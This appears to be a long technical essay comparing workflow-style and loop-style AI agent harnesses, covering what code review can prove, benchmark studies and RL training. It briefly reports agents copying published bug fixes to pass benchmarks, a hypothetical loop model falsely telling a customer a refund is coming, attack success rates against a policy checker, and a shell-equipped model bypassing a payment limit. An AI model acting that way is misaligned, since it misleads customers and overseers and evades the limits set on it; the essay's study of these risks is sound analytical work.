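Checks in tools can block an action, but they can't make the model take one. In the workflow, a reviewer can prove that a claim will be paid if it passes the policy test and gets any required staff approval, unless the payment system fails. In the loop, the model might obtain approval, fail to issue the payment and still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The shop could add code that keeps the run going until an approved refund is paid, but each rule of that kind restores part of the workflow.

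The workflow can send the customer only one of four fixed sentences, while the loop sends whatever the model writes. Sankar and colleagues also tested their checker against attackers who tried to mislead the agent. When the harm was in the agent's answer rather than in a tool call, attacks on customer-service and travel agents succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checker and 41.0% without it.

Some company rules concern the conversation itself. An agent may have to offer an exchange before it refunds anything, or make sure that the customer has really agreed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that a guard that receives only the tool call cannot check such conditions, so it gives the whole conversation to a second model, which passes or blocks the call. This may work well in practice, but reading the code then establishes only that no call goes ahead unless the second model has passed it. Whether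 the customer agreed is still left to that model to judge.

### Fairness, and branches that depend on a judgement

Line 6 of the workflow looks much like line 2. A reviewer can see where the agent decides on a claim, what information the model receives and what follows from each answer. But the answer comes from the model's weights, so the reviewer can't tell from the code which customers will be refused. For example, the code would look the same even if the model were stricter with people who write poor English.

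The workflow does help somewhat with fairness, because a developer can restrict what the model sees. If line 5 passed the model only the purchase date and the product's condition, a reviewer could prove that the customer's name did not directly affect the verdict. In the loop, the whole account stays in the context once the model has opened it.

The developer could also replace the verdict with a fixed rule, such as a refund for any unused product within 30 days. The reviewer could then prove that customers with the same recorded facts get the same result, which is one part of fairness. Someone would still have to decide whether a product is unused and whether 30 days is reasonable. The loop can't get the same guarantee from its tools. `pay_refund` could reject claims older than 30 days, but a model that wrongly refused a customer a refund would never call the tool.

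For the rest, the shop needs evidence about outcomes. It could send the agent pairs of claims that differ only in the customer's name, or compare past decisions across groups of customers. It needs this evidence for both versions, because the model's weights already determine the verdict in the workflow. Switching from this workflow to a loop therefore takes away less of what the code can establish about fairness than about the other two properties.

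### How reviewable real harnesses have been

The refund workflow has nine lines. If real workflows were too tangled for anyone to read, replacing them with loops would cost reviewers little.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions, such as what drives the loop, which tools the model has and how the harness shortens its history. The study leaves out Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot Workspace because their makers had not published readable source code. Without it, outsiders could not review the code of these harnesses, whether thick or thin.

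Only two of the 13 agents, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, were workflows, in which code determined the order of the main steps. The user directed the work in Aider, the model did in nine others, and Prometheus combined code and model. The sample includes only coding agents, and businesses may use fixed workflows more often for tasks like refunds.

A reviewer can prove some things about the harnesses with more fixed structure by reading their code. Agentless is a series of ten separate stages that pass files to one another, with no way back to an earlier stage. Prometheus is a graph whose transitions a reviewer can inspect, and each step has its own tools. At the step where the model writes a test that reproduces a bug, its only tool reads files. This works like withholding `open_account` until the identity check has succeeded. Restricting the tools guarantees less at the step that verifies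 a fix, because the only tool there runs commands, which can do almost anything.

Most of the other designs were harder to follow. The number of tools ranged from 0 to 37, and 11 of the 13 agents combined several kinds of loop. For example, an agent might work step by step but also retry whole attempts or repair its code after each failed test. Moatless Tools, the agent with 37 tools, explores a tree of possible solutions. It gives each branch a score between −100 and +100, then uses the scores and the number of earlier visits to choose where to continue. Anyone can read that arithmetic, but a model supplies the scores. In AutoCodeRover, one call to a model describes in ordinary language which searches to run, and a second call converts the description into a form the code can run. Both harnesses are thick and contain many branches like line 6.

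Rombaut did the analysis alone, using AI assistants to navigate unfamiliar code, and later checked 296 of the study's claims against the source. He found that 267 were right, 19 needed correcting, mostly because line numbers had shifted, and 10 were slight simplifications. So one person can describe the structure of 13 harnesses quite accurately, at least by that person's own check. The study did not attempt the different task of predicting what an agent will do.

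Harness code also changes quickly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. One of the five, Qwen Code, averaged ten, so a week-long review of it would be about ten releases out of date when finished.

The same team tested how much these changes matter. They took 35 successive releases of Qwen Code and ran each of them twice on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks, always with the same model. The share of bugs fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend. Meanwhile, the amount of text the model processed rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

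Version 0.1.5, released a day after 0.1.4, brought one of the largest jumps in token use. Its developers had rewritten the tools for searching code and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. The agent fixed the same share of bugs as before but used 52% more tokens. The changes had passed all the project's automated tests, which check that the software functions correctly but don't measure how well the agent works or how many tokens it uses. Anyone could read the new code, but its effect depended on how the model responded to the changes.

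This is good evidence that reading a harness's code is not enough to predict how the agent will behave, but it is weaker evidence about workflows. Qwen Code derives from Gemini CLI, in which the model chooses each step, so its control flow is thin even though it has a lot of other code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also studied only one harness in this depth, with one model. A pipeline like Agentless might have been more predictable, but neither study tested whether reviewers could predict what one would do.

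### Does a short loop leave less to check?

A supporter of thin harnesses could reply that this complexity is a reason to get rid of workflow code. A short loop gives a reviewer fewer lines to read and fewer parts that might interact unexpectedly.

The refund example partly supports this. Once the rules are in the tools, a reviewer can establish the $100 limit from `pay_refund` and the approval records it checks, without reading the loop. The proof for the workflow relied on `pay_refund` appearing only once, so it would fail if a developer later added a branch for loyal customers with its own payment line. But a workflow can also use the protected version of `pay_refund`, so a developer can get this advantage with either design by putting the rule in the tool.

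The loop's code has fewer interactions because it no longer describes how the steps fit together. The agent still has to combine an identity check, an account, an approval and a payment, but it now works out the order as it runs. The shorter code therefore gives a reviewer less information about what will happen.

Loops in real products are also much longer than seven lines. Joshi examined Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, and found 62 exits in the function that runs the loop, meaning places where the code leaves or restarts the loop. The code must handle lost connections, half-finished replies and users who press Stop. Joshi set out 83 precise statements that should be true of such code, for example that every tool call the model issues has exactly one result. A reviewer can test a property like this without knowing what the model will choose. When Joshi applied a related checklist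 of 30 items to Crewroom, 11 held, 14 failed and 5 remained untested. The failures included rules about which commands may run without approval and about hiding login credentials from the agent's tools. This is one developer's assessment of one harness, using a list that came largely from building it, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

The reply is weakest for harnesses that give the model a command line, as many thin ones do. If the shop replaced its four tools with a command line on a server that can reach the payment system, the check inside `pay_refund` would no longer guarantee the $100 limit, because the model could write a command that contacts the payment system directly. Sankar and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their checker against attacks. It could not determine what general shell commands would do, so it blocked them. To allow such commands, the shop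 would have to enforce the limit in the payment system itself, and the reviewer would have to read that system's code too.

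## The evidence that developers are removing workflow code

Nearly everything a reviewer could prove about the refund workflow depended on code that fixes the order of the steps. If developers are deleting such code from their agents, reviewers are losing the ability to prove it. Several companies have described what they deleted and why, and researchers have compared different harnesses using the same model.

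### What Anthropic removed

The most detailed account is a March 2026 Anthropic post by Prithvi Rajasekaran, who built a harness that writes whole applications over several hours. Rajasekaran treats each part of a harness as an assumption about something the model can't do on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start or become outdated when a better model arrives.

The harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it and graded each sprint. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One agreement listed 27 criteria. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

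Rajasekaran first ran this harness with Claude Opus 4.5 and compared it with a single agent at building a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but its games were playable. In the single agent's version, the characters did not respond to the controls.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt removed much of it at once. The simplified version could not match the original, and it was hard to tell which missing part caused this. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

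| Part | Reason for having it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which restart the agent with an empty context and handover notes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as its context filled | Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets |
| Sprints | They divided the job into pieces the model could manage | Rajasekaran dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
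| Evaluator | The generator overrated its own work | With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the evaluation from each sprint to the end of the build |
| Planner | Without it, the generator built fewer features | Rajasekaran kept it |

Without sprints, Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that did not capture any sound.

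This is one developer's judgement of a few builds, but it shows what kind of logic is being removed. From the sprint rules, a reviewer could learn that the generator would build one feature at a time and that each would be tested. A model did the grading, so the reviewer could not know how strict the test would be, as with line 6 of the refund workflow. Now the generator decides the order, and only the final evaluation has a fixed place. Rajasekaran doesn't expect harnesses to disappear, and argues that better models allow new designs for harder tasks.

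In Anthropic's April 2026 guide to harness design, Lance Martin describes smaller decisions that developers can leave to the model. A harness normally puts the whole result of a tool call into the model's context. If the model can write code, it can instead extract one column from a large table and discard the rest. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, letting Opus 4.6 filter tool results this way raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

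Martin's figures on compaction are better evidence that the benefit depends on the model. Anthropic let three models summarise their own history during BrowseComp tasks. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how much room it had for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A developer who tested only Sonnet 4.5 would have had good reason to keep managing context in code.

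Anthropic has since designed a hosted service with further removals of workflow code in mind. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the service's harness as a loop that calls Claude and passes on its tool calls. The loop is separate from the log and from the place where commands run, so engineers can replace it without changing either.

### Vercel's data agent

Vercel, a web hosting company, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data by writing database queries. In *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, Qu reports that the team spent months on specialised tools, detailed prompts and careful context management, but the agent was slow and fragile and needed constant maintenance. The team then deleted most of the code and gave the model a single tool that runs any command.

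ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) compares two versions of an agent. The old version had 18 tools and succeeded 80% of the time. The new one, running on Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded every time, ran 3.5 times as fast, and used 37% fewer tokens and 42% fewer steps. A perfect score suggests that the test questions were few or easy, so the savings are probably more informative than the success rate. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* reports a similar result for an agent that summarises sales calls. After the team replaced most of the custom tools, the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 a call and the summaries improved.

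According to Vercel, developers of the old d0 wrote a separate function for each business metric. A reviewer could read a function to learn how the agent calculated, say, monthly revenue. The new agent browses files that describe the company's data and then writes its own query. The reviewer can still read those files, but the code no longer guarantees that the agent will use the right definition of revenue. The agent is still restricted to reading the data warehouse and cannot change it.

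A command line isn't the best tool for every job. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compares three agents that answered questions about software bug reports and proposed changes. One wrote database queries, one used a command line on a folder of files, and one could only search and read the files. The command-line agent was good at searching text, but the database agent did better when a question required combining tables. This is evidence for choosing a suitable tool, but not for having code decide when the agent uses it.

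### Developers who keep adding

Other developers say that the harness matters more than ever. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that, in his experience, a good harness around a decent model beats a bad harness around a great one. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) examined 246 open-source repositories that contain harnesses for coding agents or parts of them, some with hundreds of thousands of followers on GitHub. It found very little measurement of what harness engineering achieves. The main exception was a test of one model in eight harnesses on 25 tasks, where the success rate ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks.

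GitHub has added code to its Copilot assistant that selects tools for the model to consider. Copilot had access to so many tools that the model wasted calls looking for the right one. Now, before the model opens any group of tools, the harness uses a second model to compare the meaning of the user's request with that of each tool, and offers the closest matches. This adds code to the harness but hardly makes it easier to review, because a reader can see that the code ranks the tools, but the ranking itself depends on the second model's weights.

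These reports conflict less than they seem to. A "good harness" can mean useful tools, clear instructions and reliable recovery from errors, and a developer can improve all three while the model still chooses every step. Developers' reports also rarely separate the effect of the harness from that of the model or the tasks, which would require comparing harnesses with the same model on the same tasks. mini-SWE-agent's published results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, but Barbaste and colleagues warn that the figures come from different models and dates.

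### Freehand

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026) tests a harness that leaves almost everything to the model. It applies Sutton's bitter lesson to harnesses and argues that fixed rules help weaker models but limit stronger ones.

Freehand gives the model a command line as its only tool, an editable file containing the conversation history, and a meter that shows the context size, tokens used, cost and time elapsed after every turn. The instructions take about 200 words and describe the environment without prescribing a way of working. The model sets the time limit for each command and chooses what to keep, shorten or delete in the history. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools, compared with 350 tokens and one tool for Freehand.

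The evaluation compared Freehand with the harness supplied by each model's maker, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The five benchmarks covered computer systems and security, scientific computing, research and engineering, desktop use, and office automation. Freehand scored higher in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark tested, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49% less. The largest gap was on the desktop tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% at $3.96 per task in Freehand and 68.3% at $14.94 per task in Codex.

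Chance is a poor explanation for these results. If the harnesses were equally good and the 11 combinations were independent, Freehand would come first in all of them about once in 2,000 attempts (½¹¹ = 1/2,048). But the first-party harnesses won with less capable models.

To find the source of the gain, the team put parts of Codex back. *Хватит командовать нейросетями* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper, gives the results for the 105 research and engineering tasks. Restoring Codex's instructions and tools lowered the score from 67.5% to 63.7% and raised the average cost by 68%. The drop in score is about four tasks, so the rise in cost is the clearer effect. Removing the model's control over its history affected accuracy much less.

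Some of the advantage came from a simple decision about how long to wait for a command. During one long computation, mini-SWE-agent stopped waiting for each command after 30 seconds, so the model checked on the running process 334 times and the task cost $70.77. In Freehand, the model allowed up to 24 minutes for a single command and finished the task for $2.28.

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, found the same effect in a much smaller experiment. They wrote two harnesses, one that prescribed a sequence of steps and a minimal one modelled on Freehand, and ran two Claude models twice on each of eight tasks in both harnesses. The models passed the seven ordinary tasks every time in both, and the minimal harness was 13% to 17% cheaper. The eighth task needed a build that took 35 seconds, but the prescriptive harness stopped commands after 20 seconds. The models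 passed this task in one of four attempts with the prescriptive harness and in all four with the minimal one. Haiku 5.5, the weaker model, did better in the minimal harness, so the experiment did not reproduce the reversal that Zeng and colleagues reported. The tasks may have been too easy for either model to need help.

### Measuring a harness against a rerun

A model's replies vary, so the same agent passes somewhat different tasks each time it attempts a benchmark. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han compare that variation with the differences between harnesses. They ran seven models in three harnesses, then reran many of those combinations unchanged. If two runs in one harness differ as much as two runs in different harnesses, the comparison has not shown that the harness matters.

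The harnesses were mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source product. Mini-SWE-agent sends the model about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 16,600 for Claude Code. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted most of the rest, of which 445 could be scored.

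On those 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across the four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. An average gap of more than about one point is therefore unlikely. For any single model, the test could rule out only a gap of more than five points.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of such tasks was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of harness and 26% after a change of model. The overlap between the sets of files that the agent edited in two attempts followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, it was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for different harnesses and 0.74 for different models.

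One pair of runs shows why the control matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had done only the second run could have published that difference as an effect of the harness. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

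There were exceptions, so a harness that suits one model or set of tasks may not suit another. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The most likely cause is a cap on reply length. When a reply reached the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, although the two harnesses were less than two points apart on the larger set.

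Liu and Han also altered Claude Code. They removed its editing tools, removed its command line, and switched to a release from a year earlier. After each change, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks. Developers could delete a good deal of code from such a harness without the model failing many more tasks.

Costs varied more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, while the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 varied by less than 10%. The harness with the shortest instructions was not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, a larger harness, because it took 141 steps instead of 104.

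### Which parts still help

Because whole products differ in many ways at once, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote their own harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept its loop unchanged, and varied three parts. They tested it on two coding benchmarks with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model, none of them among the strongest available.

In one comparison, models had either a command line alone or one plus separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. The separate tools helped models that were poor at writing commands. Models that wrote commands well managed with the command line alone and cost much less, because they could combine several operations in one call.

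The planning part required the model to keep a written plan, which the harness showed it at every step. Weaker models solved more tasks with the plan because it helped them keep going until they attempted a fix. Stronger models solved about as many tasks with or without it, but the plan saved money by cutting unnecessary checks after an edit.

Context management had the most lasting value. It mattered more as the researchers shrank the model's context window, mainly because it kept runs from ending when the history no longer fit. A better model may need less help with planning, but every model has a context limit.

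### Tests that found larger differences

Some comparisons favour thicker harnesses. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 on the ProgramBench benchmark in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3 in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 and 52.8. The researchers' own small harness, NanoHarness, closed most of the gap. Its subagents, which handle particular parts of a task, more than doubled the number of tool calls with the Qwen model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares older results from a command-line benchmark, on which GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex.

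Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on a set of 300 office and software tasks. Each task consists of several modules, such as updating a record or writing a consistent report. The score for a task is

*Q* = *g* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *x* is 1 for a module that passes and 0 for one that fails, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The factor *g* is 0 if the agent broke a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data, and 1 otherwise. An agent that fails only a module worth 0.21 scores 0.79.

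The average scores of the seven harnesses ranged from 59.7 to 66.3. An earlier version of the benchmark, with six harnesses, had a spread of 23.8 points, which Liu and Han cite as an example of the large effects that people attribute to harnesses. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses are between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart in the current version. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they are 39.2 points apart.

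These averages don't show which models and harnesses work well or badly together. On the 274 text-only tasks, Kimi-K3 averaged 66.0 across all harnesses, Claude Code averaged 65.9 across all models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the effects of model and harness added up, Kimi-K3 in Claude Code would score 66.0 + 65.9 − 65.0 = 66.9. It scored 60.0, about 7 points lower than the usual performance of the model and harness would predict.

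Tests of other kinds of work also found that a good harness for one model could be a poor one for another. *OfficePrism* (2026) covers business operations, *PolyWorkBench* (2026) long tasks in several languages, and *ShellBench* (2026) everyday jobs. On *ShellBench*, Codex was the best of five harnesses for Qwen 3.8 Flash and the worst for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Test | Gap between the best and worst harness for the same model |
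|---|---|
| Harness-Bench | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth |
| *OfficePrism* | 3.5 to 15.4 points, with a median of 8.6 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | 0.9 points for GLM-5.1, 22.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| *ShellBench* | 13.0 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash, 9.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports an analysis of the same benchmark in which a lean harness kept its accuracy at a lower cost.

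### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is noise. Liu and Han point out that ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, while most published comparisons, including Harness-Bench and most of Agents' Last Exam, ran each combination once. Small benchmarks add to the noise. With 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and the 20-point range that Zaninotto reported came from 25 tasks.

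Some studies also measure how well someone wrote the adapter, the code that passes benchmark tasks to the harness and returns its answers. Liu and Han give the example of a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That gap has nothing to do with whether the model or the harness code plans the work.

Stronger models also tended to be less sensitive to the harness. On Harness-Bench, the rank correlation between a model's average score and how much its scores varied between harnesses was −0.76. Fan and colleagues' results on planning and the reversal in the Freehand tests fit the same trend. Claude Opus 4.8 is an exception, since on PolyWorkBench it was far more sensitive to the harness than GLM-5.1. It did best in Claude Code, its maker's own harness, and a model trained in one harness may do worse in others.

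Several of the largest effects had simple causes, such as a 30-second limit on commands or a cap on the length of replies. Fixing them takes a few lines of code and doesn't require a workflow. These causes also help explain why the Freehand results differ from those of Liu and Han. A short time limit does little harm when the agent is fixing a small bug, but it does a lot of harm when the agent is running a long computation. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 93% to 95% of the larger set of bugs in every harness, which left little room for any harness to do better.

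These tests provide less evidence about workflows than their titles might suggest. In Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the model chooses the next step, so the tests mostly compared different instructions, tools and limits around thin control flow. None of them ran a current model both in a pipeline like Agentless and in a loop. The best evidence that developers are removing fixed sequences is still Anthropic's and Vercel's accounts of what they deleted, along with the absence of pipelines from the products that researchers now choose to compare.

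This weakens the 2023 argument's premise that an agent's abilities come mostly from how developers combine model calls. On ordinary coding tasks, a strong model needs very little code around it. The premise holds up better for weaker models and for tasks near the limit of what a model can do, such as Rajasekaran's multi-hour builds, where the planner and evaluator were still worth using.

### What pass rates cannot show

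A pass rate counts the tasks whose final result was acceptable, regardless of how the agent got there. In their early runs, Liu and Han gave the agents web access. In 71% of the attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub. The benchmark's tests check only whether the repair works, so they can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one. The researchers noticed the copying, discarded those runs and cut off the network.

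Agents with nearly equal average scores can also treat people differently, which the averages don't show. On the text-only tasks of Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 68.0 in the Hermes harness and 68.3 in Goose. One task was to collect application documents. A participant had sent a revised résumé, and an earlier declaration was still valid. The agent kept both documents in Goose, but in Hermes it recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder.

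A pass rate also does not fall when a harness loses a safeguard that the test never needed. The file tools in Fan and colleagues' harness refuse to overwrite a file that the agent has not read. When the researchers left the model with only the command line, they also removed that check. Models that were good with commands did as well as before, but a reviewer could no longer prove that the agent reads a file before changing it. VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026) points out that Freehand has no sandbox and does not ask for approval before it runs a command. Freehand's higher scores are not evidence that a company could safely do without a sandbox or command approval.

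Testing can also miss rare failures. If an agent attempts 500 tasks and does nothing harmful, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.6%. The line of code that stops unapproved refunds above $100 applies to every run, including untested cases.

Most of this evidence also comes from programming, which suits agent loops unusually well. The agent can run the project's tests and try again if a repair fails, and the developer can discard the result if it never succeeds. A shop's refund agent can't run a test to check whether a customer deserved the money, and the shop may not get a mistaken payment back. High scores for thin harnesses on bug repair are therefore a weak reason for the shop to remove its workflow code.

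## Where the removed decision logic goes: weights and written instructions

After Rajasekaran deleted the sprint rules from Anthropic's application builder, the agent still had to build the features in some order. Code no longer determined that order, so it had to come from the model's weights, the text in its context, or both. Reviewers cannot read a rule directly from the weights as they could from code, although researchers have some methods for examining a model's internals. Written instructions are easy to read, but the model may not follow them.

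### How training turns a procedure into a habit

A language model first learns to predict text. Many developers then train it on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, as Habryka predicted in 2023. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this with Composer 2, a coding model that it built from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the process, which in outline has four steps:

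1. The model makes several separate attempts at a coding task, in the same harness that Cursor's customers use.
2. Cursor scores each attempt on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered.
3. The training program changes the weights so that the replies in the better attempts become more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.
4. The process repeats with new tasks.

Let π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the reply *a*ₜ in the context *c*ₜ. Leaving out terms that keep the training stable, the change in the weights is proportional to the average, over all attempts, of

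(*R* − *R̄*) × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

*R* is the score of the attempt, and *R̄* is the mean score of all attempts at the same task. The term ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the direction of weight change that makes the reply *a*ₜ more probable. The update therefore makes every reply in an attempt more probable if the attempt scored above the mean, and less probable if it scored below.

Suppose the model tries four times to repair `auth.ts`. Twice it runs the tests first and succeeds (*R* = 1), and twice it edits the file immediately and fails (*R* = 0). The mean of *R* is ½, so each successful attempt counts with a factor of +½ and each failed one with −½. The model becomes slightly more likely to run the tests first, and also to repeat everything else it did in the successful attempts, including steps that made no difference. Over thousands of tasks, a useless step appears about as often in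 failures as in successes, so the changes to its likelihood roughly cancel, while a useful step keeps becoming more likely. Eventually the model may run the tests first almost every time, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

The formula applies to every reply in the same way. A model can plan, delegate, summarise or stop in a reply, so training can make any of these habitual.

| Decision | When code makes it | When the model makes it |
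|---|---|---|
| Make a plan | Code requests a plan before the first edit | The reply contains a plan or a call to a to-do list tool |
| Start a sub-agent | Code starts a fixed set of workers | The reply contains a call to a tool that creates an agent |
| Summarise the history | Code drops the oldest messages | The reply is a summary of whatever the model selects |
| Stop | Code ends the run after the last step | The reply contains no tool call |

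Developers still write rules for these decisions, but the rules now affect the score. Cursor lowers the score when the model creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. Its engineers also watch for unintended habits. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers add further rewards when they see such behaviour.

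Cursor's scoring also affects when the model stops. It subtracts a penalty for effort:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

The quantity *x* combines the amount of thinking, the number of tool calls and turns, and the length of the output. The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, and the next 5 units add another 2. An extra step therefore adds more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one. A reader of this formula would learn that training favours quick work on easy requests. But the penalty applies only during training, so unlike a step limit in the harness, it can't guarantee that a run will end by a certain point.

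### Learned summaries and learned delegation

Compaction, the summarizing of a history that has grown too long, is a case where training replaces a detailed written procedure. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cursor researchers Cassano and Rush, describes how their model does it. When the history reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request for a summary. The model reasons about what to keep and writes the summary. The harness then starts a new context with that summary and adds some records, such as the remaining tasks. During training, the score for the finished task applies to the summaries as well as the actions. An attempt tends to score badly if a summary omits something the agent needs later, so training makes such summaries less likely.

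Cassano and Rush compared the trained model with a carefully tuned compaction prompt, which ran to thousands of tokens and had nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. That prompt produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needs little more than the sentence "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own tasks, it halved the error caused by compaction.

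A reviewer could check whether the long prompt included an instruction to preserve, for example, the user's restrictions on what the agent may change. The short prompt has no such instruction, though a reviewer can still read the summaries the model writes. In one task of 170 turns, the model reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000, with headings for the goal, the changes so far and what was still broken. A reader can see what the model kept in that task, but the criterion for keeping it is in the weights.

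Decisions about delegation have also moved from the harness to the model in at least one product. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one model, the orchestrator, creates other agents during the run and gives each a role, a model, tools and a context. Creating an agent is one of the orchestrator's actions, so no list of agents exists before the run. By contrast, a reader of Rajasekaran's harness could name its three agents and their jobs before it ran.

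Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to make these choices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) summarises Moonshot's technical report, in which the orchestrator learns through reinforcement learning to run up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot gives figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. The review found no other industrial system, among those it covers, whose makers had publicly disclosed such training. Claude Code also lets a model start sub-agents, but that doesn't show that Anthropic trained a model to do it. It is therefore unclear how widespread learned delegation is.

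Sometimes the model writes new workflow code. *HarnessX* (2026) mentions a Claude Code feature called Dynamic Workflows, in which the model generates a harness script tailored to the task. People can read the script to see the order of the steps, but they cannot review it before deployment because it does not exist until the agent is running.

### Habits that fit one harness

Cursor trains its model in the product's own harness so that the model has the same tools and structure in training and in use. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers of leading models increasingly do the same, and the harness becomes part of how the agent behaves. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a research agent whose developers gave it a deliberately simple harness with five tools and improved its scientific abilities by changing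 the weights rather than adding to the harness.

If training puts harness-specific habits into the weights, a model should do worse when someone moves it to another harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested this with models that other teams had fine-tuned to fix bugs. Most developers of open coding models collect their training examples in one harness, OpenHands. The three researchers ran four such fine-tuned models, and the models they came from, in up to four harnesses. These are the percentages of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified for two of the fine-tuned models, both trained on OpenHands examples:

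| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, fine-tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Its starting model scored 11 points lower, so about 18 points of the drop came with the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still did better than its starting model in mini-SWE-agent, so some of what it had learned was useful outside OpenHands.

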